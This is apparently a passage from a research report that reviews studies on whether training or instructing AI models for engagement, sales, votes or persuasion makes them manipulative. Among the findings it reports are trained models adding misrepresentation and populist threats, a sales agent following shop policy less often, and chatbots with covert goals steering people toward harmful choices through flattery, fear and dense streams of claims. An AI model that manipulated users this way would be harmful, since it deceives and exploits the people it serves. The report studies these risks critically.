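OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a similar trial with ChatGPT itself, reported in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 981 people completed four weeks of using ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Some had only text, while others had a voice mode that the researchers had instructed to be either more engaging or more distant than usual.

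In a month-long trial, people who used ChatGPT longer were lonelier, less social and more emotionally dependent on it at the end. This is a correlation, and loneliness could easily be the cause of the heavier use, because lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how a month of using ChatGPT compares with a month without it.

The evidence on the engaging voice is less clear. An early analysis linked both voice modes to less loneliness and less dependence than text, after adjusting for how long people used them. That adjustment could hide harm, because a more engaging voice might do harm by making people talk longer. The engaging voice with no assigned topic was the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users. A summary of the trial's full report, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended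 Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), gives no overall effect of any assigned condition. The safest conclusion is that making the voice more engaging did not clearly help or hurt the average participant.

A company that tracks only its average user may miss a small group whose emotional use is high or rising, though. Phang and colleagues also ran automated classifiers on over three million ChatGPT conversations to find signs of emotional use, such as affection or seeking support. Most of the roughly 6,000 heavy voice mode users they studied showed almost none. In the top tenth, such signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. Over time, emotional use stayed level or declined for most users but rose in a small group.

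*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found no significant effect on people's social health over 21 days, though companion apps might be expected to have stronger effects than ChatGPT. The comparison group played word games, and *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that these were more habit-forming than the companion when researchers checked four weeks after the trial.

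Trials like these recruit people who may not have wanted a companion, whereas actual users chose one. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed active users of Character.AI twice, about a year apart, and linked sustained companionship to lower well-being through less contact with other people. Only 439 of the original 1,182 answered the second survey, and nobody assigned them to use the app, so the link may not be causal. Many users do leave within about a year, since 108 of those 439 had stopped using chatbots altogether by the second survey.

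### Is it attachment or addiction?

Researchers disagree about what to call these bonds. In psychology, an attachment figure is someone a person wants to stay close to, turns to in distress, relies on as a secure base for exploring, and misses when apart. Addiction involves losing control of a habit or continuing it despite harm. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues that checked 12 studies of robots and chatbots against these definitions. The reviewers concluded that people form meaningful connections with these systems, but that the studies do not establish true attachment or a distinct addiction.

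The review helps correct loose language, but it is small and not presented as comprehensive. By contrast, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* presents attachment as a clear framework for explaining how chatbots create deep bonds. Measurement is also unsettled. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* notes that chatbot addiction has no official diagnosis, and *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that young adults' accounts of their own dependence did not fit some existing scales.

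Whether we call users attached or addicted matters less to the question of optimization than it might seem. Kirk and colleagues measured sadness at the end of a conversation, which is at most one part of attachment. But an assistant can put pressure on people without causing a clinical disorder. Jessie, for example, kept strangers talking after fifteen minutes, though nobody would call them attached or addicted.

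Stronger bonds can also make a company's mistakes harder to undo. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that some users grieve when an update changes a companion's personality. If a company discovers that its companion has become too clingy, fixing it may therefore upset the most devoted users, on whom the company's retention figures depend.

### Does it pay?

If holding on to users lost money, companies would have a selfish reason to stop. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* describes companion apps as having sessions that rival those of gaming platforms but losing many users in the long run. One might expect this pattern from a product that is better at delaying exits than at giving people reasons to return.

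Legal trouble can add to a company's losses. Character.AI has faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, and in October 2025 it announced it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, giving up engagement from that group.

The lawsuits concern much more serious matters than how assistants respond to goodbyes, so they are weak evidence that trying to keep users from leaving is itself expensive for companies. In the audit of farewells, PolyBuzz and Talkie produced manipulative replies about twice as often as Character.AI did.

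Lawsuits, and perhaps new laws on companion chatbots, are most likely to deter behaviour that people recognize as abusive. They are a much weaker deterrent to "one more thing" messages, which kept people in the conversation longest in the experiments without making them more inclined to sue or quit.

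## Does training on sales, clicks or votes produce urgency and fear?

Salespeople have long told customers to hurry, and a model trained on sales might learn to do the same, with lines like "only two left" or "don't wait until it breaks", even if its developer never asked for them. An operator can also instruct a model to push a product, but if the model then becomes pushy, that only shows that it follows instructions. To test the effect of optimization, researchers need to compare the same model, with the same instructions, before and after training on sales.

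Several teams have trained models on sales, clicks or votes. They mostly measured deception or business results, so their evidence on urgency and fear is indirect.

### Three simulated markets

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before and after training. They gave each model three jobs. In sales, it wrote a one-paragraph pitch for an electronics product, based on the product's Amazon description. In elections, it turned a candidate's biography into a short campaign speech. On social media, it wrote a post about a news article, meant to get as many likes as possible. All three sets of instructions told the model to stay faithful to the source.

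Another model, GPT-4o mini, simulated an audience of 20 people, each with a short biography. Some were film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each audience member read two competing texts, wrote down their thoughts and chose one of the texts.

The researchers then trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model to imitate the text that most of the audience chose and discarded the other. In text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two texts, so that it could learn something about why one won. They used 1,024 products, candidates or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

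In the tests, simulated audiences chose between a trained model's text and the untrained model's, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. Llama won 56.3% of the sales comparisons after rejection fine-tuning and 55.9% after text feedback. Qwen barely improved at sales, winning 50.1% and 50.5%. The trained models won 52.4% to 54.9% of the election comparisons and 52.4% to 57.5% of the social media ones.

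GPT-4o checked the texts for several kinds of harm:

| Share of texts that GPT-4o flagged for | Model | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Populist language in elections | Qwen | 26.7% | 30.0% | 29.9% |
| | Llama | 23.0% | 24.5% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
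| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

Most of the harms increased, but the relative figures can make the increases look larger than they are. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57%, which amounts to about five more pitches in a test set of 1,024. The paper's abstract also pairs gains and harms from different runs. Its 6.3% increase in sales comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, while its 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama after text feedback. In the first run, misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in harm.

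Llama's social media posts got more likes and contained less disinformation, so competing for an audience does not always make a model less accurate.

El and Zou repeated the experiments with a different audience, which they described only by age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populist language rose again for both models and both training methods. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

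The repeat also gives an idea of how noisy the measurements are. Before training on either audience, Llama's disinformation rate on social media was 7.78% in one set of experiments and 5.86% in the other. That gap is almost as large as the drop after training. The increases in misrepresentation and populist language are more convincing because they appeared in all eight comparisons, though most were small.

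### Was any of this alarm?

None of El and Zou's five checks measured fear or urgency. The disinformation check tested whether a text contained numbers not in the source. In one example, the trained model raised the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80, but the check would also have caught a number that made the attack seem less serious.

Populist language comes closest to alarm. In one example, the untrained model's output described a candidate as a defender of the Constitution, while the trained versions' outputs added an enemy and a threat by referring to "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". But the check was for charged phrases such as "fight for the people" and "the system is broken", which a speech can include without frightening anybody.

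How strongly did the audience favour populist speeches? El and Zou's figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose that a share *p* of the untrained model's speeches is populist, and that a populist speech beats a non-populist one with probability *w*. If the audience chooses between two random speeches, the populist share among the winners is

$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,w.$$

The first term covers pairs in which both speeches are populist, and the second covers mixed pairs. If rejection fine-tuning reproduced the mix of winners exactly, *w* would have to be about 0.58 to explain Qwen's increase from 26.7% to 30.0%, and about 0.54 to explain Llama's from 23.0% to 24.5%. Both values imply a small advantage, similar to the one negative words gave headlines on Upworthy. El and Zou trained for only one round, so a campaign that kept collecting votes and retraining could reach a much higher share of populist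 speeches.

An invented deadline or a false claim of low stock in a sales pitch would probably count as misrepresentation, because GPT-4o was checking for unfair or deceptive commercial practices. It flagged at most 2.6% of pitches in the main experiments, so blatant false scarcity was probably rare. Pressure without a false claim, such as "Don't miss out, order today!", could easily have passed. In the paper's main example of misrepresentation, which involves no urgency or fear, the trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone.

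El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of pitches for 49 products and asked which would make them more likely to buy, though nobody spent any money. The participants preferred the pitch from Llama trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to its 55.9% win rate in simulation. The statistical test somewhat overstates the certainty of this result because it treated all 925 answers as independent, even though each person gave many.

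Deception can explain only a small part of this preference. If GPT-4o flagged 2.6% of the trained model's pitches and every one had beaten its rival, they would have added only 1.3 percentage points to the win rate. People must also have liked something else, perhaps more detail, livelier wording or a stronger push to buy. El and Zou also warn that simulated audiences may prefer texts that match their own style.

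Training a model to persuade one simulated reader can also make it more persuasive to others. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to make a very small Llama model better at persuading a larger one. The trained model also became more persuasive to models from two other families. But greater persuasiveness alone doesn't show whether its arguments became more emotional.

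### Meta's ad writer

In Meta's work on Facebook ads, Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of training on clicks from real people. They built their ad writer, AdLlama, from a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and compared it with a model trained only to imitate good ads, some written by people and others by a larger model.

AdLlama's reward model learned from about seven million pairs of human-written ads. On new pairs, it picked the ad with more clicks per view only about 57% of the time. Training on this weak signal still helped. In a ten-week A/B test with 34,849 American advertisers in early 2024, the click-through rate was roughly 3.3% for those with AdLlama and 3.1% for those with the imitation model, a relative increase of 6.7%.

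Better wording may not explain the whole gain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created more variations of their ads, 19.9 on average compared with 16.8, and Meta's delivery system tends to show the variations that perform best. The extra variations alone could therefore have raised the click rate.

Jiang and colleagues do not report how the wording or tone changed, so the ads may have become more urgent or just clearer. If urgency attracted clicks, their reward model could probably have learned to score urgent ads higher, because human advertisers presumably write "last chance" quite often. It could also have learned to score them lower, since fear words reduced clicks on Upworthy.

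The team noticed that with too much training, the ads became repetitive or irrelevant even though the reward model's scores kept rising. They chose a version from before that point using a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small set of human comparisons. This is a sensible way to catch text that reads badly, but it would be less likely to catch false urgency, because a line like "Offer ends tonight!" looks normal in an ad.

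Advertisers provided another check, because AI-written text ran only if they selected it. They can reject an ad that would embarrass them, but they may be happy with one that hurries customers.

The experiment also shows why it is hard to train for clicks without encouraging clickbait. An ad that attracted many curious people who bought nothing would still have earned a high reward. A developer could also count purchases, or penalize ads that promise more than the linked page delivers. The researchers suggest that later versions should balance several goals, such as creativity and matching the tone an advertiser requests.

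### A sales agent on real websites

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes training an assistant on sales conversations, where the customer can hesitate, object or leave. Tannenbaum runs the company that sells the assistant, which he calls Javo.

Javo is a further-trained version of Qwen3-32B. The first stage of training taught it to imitate the seller in real commercial conversations. The second used 190,000 pairs of seller messages from similar points in a conversation. One message in each pair came before progress, such as a booking or a stated intention to buy, and the other came before the customer stalled or left. This stage made Javo more likely to write the first kind of message. This is close to training on conversion, although a message can precede a sale without causing it. The developers also added 34,000 examples that taught Javo to respect limits, such as not offering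 discounts the shop didn't allow.

A trial on 100 websites between May and September 2026 randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to have no assistant, Javo, or GPT-5.2 with the same interface and tools. On some sites, a further group could chat with human staff. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no assistant. Among visitors who wrote to an assistant, the share who then bought, booked or became a qualified lead was 21.6% higher with Javo than with GPT-5.2.

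Human auditors checked 2,000 randomly chosen conversations for each assistant, looking for false scarcity, false urgency and invented popularity. They found these tactics in 0.01% of Javo's messages and 0.05% of GPT-5.2's, which probably means about one message for Javo and three for GPT-5.2. Both rates are very low, and the difference between them means little.

Javo sold more mainly by doing what sales trainers recommend, at least according to the transcripts:

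| Share of conversations in which the assistant | Javo | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about needs before recommending anything | 82% | 61% |
| Tied a recommendation to a stated need | 78% | 58% |
| Resolved an objection | 60% | 39% |
| Proposed a concrete next step | 88% | 68% |

Proposing a next step can put some pressure on a customer, but asking what they need usually doesn't. Customers also did not seem to regret their purchases more often with Javo. The return rate was 4.0%, compared with 4.1% without an assistant, and cancellations and complaints were slightly lower.

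These results show that a model can learn to sell without much false urgency. But the developers told both assistants not to use these tactics and filtered their output, so the results don't show how training on sales affects urgency by itself. The auditors also counted a claim of scarcity or urgency only if the site's data did not support it. If a hotel had two rooms left, Javo could use that to hurry a customer, and the auditors would not count it.

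Revenue per visitor was 16.9% higher with Javo than with GPT-5.2, but only 10.0% higher than with no assistant. These figures imply that adding GPT-5.2 to a site reduced revenue by about 6%, which would be surprising because only 8% of visitors wrote to it.

Tannenbaum also ran a smaller comparison of Javo at different stages of training, which shows more about the effect of the limits. One test scored each version on selling to simulated customers, and another measured how often it completed retail tasks while following a shop's policy.

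| Version | Sales score (0–10) | Retail tasks completed within policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.73 | 65% |
| After imitating sellers | 6.51 | 70% |
| After also learning what precedes sales | 7.13 | 58% |
| With the examples of limits added | 7.01 | 73% |

Learning what precedes sales made the model better at selling but worse at completing tasks within the rules. Adding the examples of limits more than reversed this decline and barely lowered the model's sales score. This suggests that optimizing for sales can weaken a model's restraint when developers don't also train for restraint. The third version's messages would be the most useful to check for false urgency, but the auditors examined only the version that ran on the websites.

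### Models that follow orders to sell

Other researchers tell a model to promote something without changing the model itself. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either an ordinary search page or one of five leading models. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

When the chatbot simply listed sponsored books first, 26.8% of people chose one, not significantly more than the 22.4% who did with the search page. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people, 61.2% chose a sponsored book.

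The instruction also changed the chatbot's language. Without it, the models described sponsored and other books in almost the same way. With it, they used superlatives, emotional language and similar devices 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for others. Salvi and colleagues counted such language only if it made a book sound more appealing than its catalogue description warranted, so much of it fits the definition of emotional escalation, although the emotion was enthusiasm. The models also gave more caveats and warnings about the other books, and people were most likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where this difference was large.

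The researchers developed their 11 categories of persuasion by reading transcripts, and none covers urgency or scarcity. If the models had often told people to hurry, the researchers would probably have noticed. However, the category for enthusiastic language also includes direct commands, so it may contain some pushiness. E-books are also a poor test of urgency and fear because they don't run out and few people worry about choosing the wrong novel, so a model told to sell burglar alarms might behave very differently.

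Operators can also make urgency one of the options that an optimizer chooses from. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) describes a shopping system whose designers let it stress urgency, value, popularity or novelty in its messages. The system learned when to use each one, based on the type of customer and how customers had responded before. Click-through rose by 12.5% and conversion by 8.3%, with most of the gain among people who had ignored standard messages. These figures cover all four approaches together, so they don't show how much urgency contributed.

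A model may write pressure tactics even when nobody has asked for them or trained it on sales. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which ChatGPT, asked to design web pages, added elements that play on the fear of missing out and did not warn users about them. A likely reason is that such tactics are common in the web pages models learn from. An audit cited in the same paper found thousands of manipulative design elements on about 11,000 shopping websites. A sales assistant's pushiness is therefore weak evidence that conversion training caused it, unless someone has also checked how the assistant behaved before that training.

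### Advertising comes to ChatGPT

These experiments matter more now that some widely used assistants earn money from advertisers. ChatGPT began showing ads in February 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by late October the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them.

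As examples beyond ChatGPT, Salvi and colleagues point to ads in Google's AI search summaries and to the shopping assistants of Amazon and Walmart. Shi and colleagues cite reporting on a test of ads that appeared as sponsored follow-up questions within a chat.

According to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI is sticking more ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the original ads appeared in a labelled section beneath the chat, and OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Plus and Pro subscribers see no ads. If ads and answers are kept separate, an answer gets no extra reward for leading to a purchase, and the experiments on sales training don't directly apply to ChatGPT.

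They apply better to the ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that works out what a user wants over several messages, runs auctions among advertisers and places the ads. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) explains that the company has also expanded its tools for measuring what ads achieve. Advertisers can use these measurements to keep the wording that works. Someone who asks about a strange noise in their car could therefore get a calm answer with an urgent ad from a garage beneath it.

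Advertising could also affect the answers indirectly. A company usually earns more when people see more ads, so it has a reason to choose the version of the assistant that people use longer or more often.

### The comparison still to be made

None of these studies shows that training on sales makes a model's language more urgent or frightening. The closest result is from El and Zou, whose models used more populist language after training on simulated votes. Some of that language described political opponents as a threat, and nobody had asked for it. There is evidence that training on sales can slightly increase misrepresentation and make a model less likely to follow a shop's rules. Models have used strong emotional language in selling mainly when researchers told them to persuade, and that language was mostly enthusiastic.

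This is a gap in measurement more than evidence that conversion training is safe. El and Zou released their simulated markets, so other researchers could have a grader score the pitches for fear, time pressure and invented scarcity before and after training. They would also need products that are easier to sell through fear than a sports watch case, such as insurance, home security and medical scans.

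## Do fear and urgency work when an assistant uses them?

By the covariance result, optimizing an assistant for sales makes its answers more alarming only if alarming answers lead more people to buy, book or sign than calm ones do. None of the sales experiments tested this. In other studies, assistants tried to persuade thousands of people, and some of these studies recorded which tactics the assistants used. Fear showed no clear advantage, although hardly any of the studies tested it by itself.

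### More manipulation, similar results

In the Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues, people in Britain, the United States and India each either took a position on a public policy, divided a hypothetical sum between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two invented health supplements. About a third read information cards that favoured one option. Another third talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of promoting one option but instructions not to invent facts or deceive anyone. The rest talked to the same model, but the researchers told it to pursue its goal with manipulative tactics.

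A language model then checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues. These included false urgency, appeals to guilt, and appeals to fear, which the researchers defined as exaggerating real dangers or making up new ones. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the tested model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the most frequent cues, along with maligning other people.

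| Share of participants who | Information cards | AI with a covert goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Finance: switched to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested their bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: gave up money for a trial pack | 10% | 10% | 11% |

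The rows about switching count only people who had started out against the option that the cards or the AI promoted.

In the policy conversations, more than tripling the share of replies with manipulative cues made no significant difference to any outcome. The margin of error on the petition result is about four percentage points, so a modest effect could have gone undetected. The instruction also increased several cues at once, so a tactic that helped could have offset one that hurt.

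The health result is less reassuring. Instructing the assistant to manipulate raised the share of people who switched supplements from 41% to 55%. People are easily alarmed about their health, but the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so it's unknown whether fear contributed. Participants also rated the manipulative health assistant as more knowledgeable and more helpful, so they may have switched because they preferred talking to it. It did not get significantly more people to give up money.

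### Why fear may look weaker than it is

In the policy conversations, appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour. Maligning others and casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user were associated with more change in belief. The pattern was similar for Upworthy headlines, which got fewer clicks when they used fear words and more when they were negative about other groups.

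These correlations don't show the effect of fear, because a persuader adapts to the listener. Suppose half of all users are open-minded and change their minds 50% of the time, while the other half are stubborn and do so 20% of the time. Suppose also that an appeal to fear raises everyone's chance by five percentage points, but the model tries it on 10% of the open-minded users and 40% of the stubborn ones. Then 31% of the users who heard an appeal to fear would change their minds, compared with 38% of those who did not. Appeals to fear would seem to make users less likely to change their minds, even though they made everyone who heard them more likely to do so.

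For maligning, the bias could also go in the opposite direction if the model mostly joined in after users had begun to complain about someone. The correlations are also fragile, because Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for the number of comparisons they made. Their automated judge's ratings matched those of experts on about 95% of clear cases, but matched those of ordinary raters on only 57% of a set with many borderline cases.

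Nobody in this line of research has run a proper test, which would randomly assign people to an assistant that presents the facts in a frightening way or to one that presents the same facts calmly.

### A flood of claims

Presenting facts and evidence is a strong alternative to using fear. Most of what is known about this approach comes from politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with language models that tried to change their opinions. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Storytelling did less well than facts, and moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values, did worse than the simple instruction. The study did not include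 fear among the strategies it compared.

Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all experimental conditions, and 75% among models trained by the AI companies themselves.

The same researchers also optimized for persuasion directly. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This is much like Chai's method, except that it selects for opinion change instead of continued conversation. In two open Llama models, selecting replies this way increased persuasion by 2.3 points, added about one claim per conversation, and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The researchers did not measure how frightening the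 chosen replies were, so fear may have increased too.

Larger gains in persuasion sometimes came with larger losses of accuracy. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of about 6 claims and 16% across all conditions.

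False claims do not seem to make a model persuasive. Telling a Llama model to fabricate information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. More likely, models make false claims because they run out of good ones when pressed to keep producing more. Something similar may have happened in El and Zou's simulated markets, where misrepresentation rose with training on sales.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested how much facts matter by removing them from a model's arguments before elections in Canada and Poland. In Canada, a model arguing for Pierre Poilievre increased the share of participants who said they would vote for him by 7.2 points, but by only 2.5 points when it had to avoid facts and evidence. The restriction made no significant difference to intended votes for his rival, Mark Carney, or for either candidate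 in Poland. *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) reports that the restriction cut persuasive power by more than half in both countries, so its effect on opinions was probably clearer than its effect on intended votes.

In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on this work, Vargiu and Nai (2025) note that facts were among the strongest predictors of persuasion out of 27 strategies, and that emotional appeals were rarer and less persuasive. *Just the Facts* (2026) found something similar when AI models tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Messages that appealed to harms and empathy were associated with slightly less change in belief. These findings are also correlations, with the same weakness as those for fear in the DeepMind study.

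The political results also may not carry over to ordinary assistants, because participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). People who expect persuasion may discount an emotional appeal that would work on them if they thought the advice was neutral.

Language models can, however, persuade people by making many claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including world champion debaters. The models were more persuasive and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 claims and only tied with debaters who had received coaching. The unrestricted models also used fewer intensifying words than the humans did, so they did not win by sounding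 more emphatic. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so user ratings probably wouldn't correct the problem.

### Opinions are not purchases

A company that optimizes for conversion wants people to act, and changing their minds may take different methods from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects including child poverty and the treatment of pigs. In the larger of their two experiments, talking with a persuasive model raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

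That experiment compared eight strategies. The one that relied on facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures, although it was supposed to show that the cause was urgent.

| Strategy | Increase in petition signing |
|---|---|
| All strategies combined, as the model saw fit | 23.7 points |
| Planning when, where and how to act | 21.2 points |
| Asking for steadily larger commitments | 20.6 points |
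| Facts about the issue | 16.2 points |

The effects of the other four strategies fell between those in the last two rows. One of these strategies used vivid images to stir empathy and moral outrage, and another asked people to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing. The second resembles urgency because it focuses on the consequences of not acting. Both worked, but neither stood out. All eight strategies had fairly similar effects, so an optimizer would have only a weak reason to prefer any of them.

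An assistant trained on conversion may therefore learn to propose a next step, such as "Shall I book you in for Tuesday?", before it learns to frighten people. Javo's habit of doing this is consistent with that. In the petition experiments, the people the AI moved to act were mainly those who already supported the cause, so part of the skill seems to be getting people who are nearly persuaded to act.

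Facts can still prompt action if they concern the action itself. In the contest with human experts, the researchers also had Claude Opus 4.6 raise money for Save the Children by explaining what a donation achieves. Participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. The model increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Alarm therefore wasn't necessary to increase donations, but it might have raised more, since nobody tried a frightening version.

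### Bad choices with little urgency

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a situation closer to the worry about commercial assistants than a petition for a good cause. In the study, 233 people faced hypothetical decisions about either shopping, such as which weight-loss medication to buy, or emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants discussed the decisions with a neutral version of GPT-4o, a version with a hidden goal of promoting one of the harmful options, or a version with the same goal and a list of psychological tactics.

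In the shopping decisions, about 60% of participants moved to a harmful option after talking with either manipulative version. For the neutral version, the paper gives 28% in one place and 36% in another. In the emotional decisions, about 42% moved to a harmful option after talking with either manipulative version, compared with 13% for the neutral one.

Giving the assistant a list of tactics made almost no difference to these choices, and it may have made the hidden goal easier to notice. In the shopping decisions, 29% of participants who talked with the version that had the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those who talked with the version that had only the hidden goal.

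Urgency was on the list, but the model used it in only 3.0% of its replies about shopping and 0.3% of those about emotional problems. It used pleasant tactics, such as charm and making the user feel good, far more often. The experiment therefore shows that an assistant can lead people to bad choices without hurrying them, but not whether hurrying them would have worked better.

Both this experiment and the DeepMind study compared a model that had a covert goal with one that also had manipulative instructions, and in both the goal usually accounted for most of the effect. But this doesn't compare manipulation with honest argument, because Sabour and colleagues told even the model without those instructions to think about the user's vulnerabilities and promised it points for success, so it could work out manipulative tactics for itself.

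The effects look larger in Sabour and colleagues' experiment partly because the two teams used different comparisons. The neutral assistant in that experiment tried to help people find the good option, whereas the DeepMind information cards supported the same side as the AI. The DeepMind participants also had real money at stake, or believed they did, while Sabour and colleagues used imaginary choices. Sabour and colleagues also screened out people with mental or physical health conditions, who might have reacted more strongly to fear.

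### What health campaigns learned about fear

Public health campaigners have used fear for much longer, to discourage smoking, drinking and dangerous driving. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) combined experiments on road safety messages and found a strong effect on fear, with a correlation of 0.64. Researchers disagree about how that fear affects behavior.

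According to the most widely used theory, described in *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, a serious threat tends to produce useful action when people believe that a remedy works and that they can carry it out. Without that belief, they try to control the fear itself by avoiding the message, rejecting it or playing down the danger. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* cites a meta-analysis that found positive effects on behaviour from health messages based on this theory.

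*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* recounts critics' reply that frightening messages make people defensive and work only in rare cases. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* describes another meta-analysis, of 93 studies, which found that messages about preventing disease were more persuasive when they stressed the benefits of acting rather than the losses from not acting. That is only indirect evidence about fear, because a message can mention a loss without scaring anybody.

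Much of this research measures what people intend. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour. There, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus did not change how many people got vaccinated.

### When alarm might still pay

In theory, fear appeals work best when they pair a threat with an easy way to relieve it. This is a reason to worry about optimizing for conversion in particular, because a sales assistant nearly always has a remedy to offer. It can, for example, raise the possibility of a brain tumour and then offer a scan. Arguments about facial recognition or rail policy offer no such relief, which may be one reason fear did poorly in the DeepMind policy conversations. Clinics, insurers and sellers of burglar alarms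 are therefore the operators most likely to find that frightening users increases sales.

Alarm may also be more profitable for a single quick decision than for a lasting relationship. In the contest with human experts, the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations had disappeared when people faced a new decision about four and a half months later. Such fading doesn't matter to a clinic that counts a booking as soon as someone makes it. A subscription company has more to lose, because people who feel bullied by an assistant can cancel, much as pleading made users want to quit a companion app. This exception for one-off decisions is plausible, but none of these experiments compared one-off purchases with repeated ones.

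A model might also learn to use fear only on people who respond to it, as in the earlier example of the anxious users. The political experiments are mild evidence against this, since giving models information about the person they were talking to, or training them on it, increased persuasion by only 0.4 points on average. But those models were tailoring political arguments, and someone already frightened about a symptom may be much easier to identify than someone undecided about taxes.

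Optimizing an assistant to change opinions seems more likely to favour large numbers of claims than openly alarming language, and optimizing it to prompt action may favour plans and commitments. But a claim can itself be alarming. An assistant could terrify someone with a mild headache by calmly listing thirty true statements about brain tumours, late diagnoses and survival rates, and a check for emotional language would not detect the problem.

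## Which countermeasures reduce the pressure?

A filter for emotional words would miss that calm list of thirty true statements about brain tumours, so developers need remedies that act earlier or detect more than emotional wording. They can change the signal they optimize, correct it for tone, or withhold a version that escalates. Lawmakers can ban some tactics or make them expensive. A few of these remedies have worked in experiments on regret, flattery or hostility, but hardly anyone has tested them on alarm.

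### Rating the advice after it has played out

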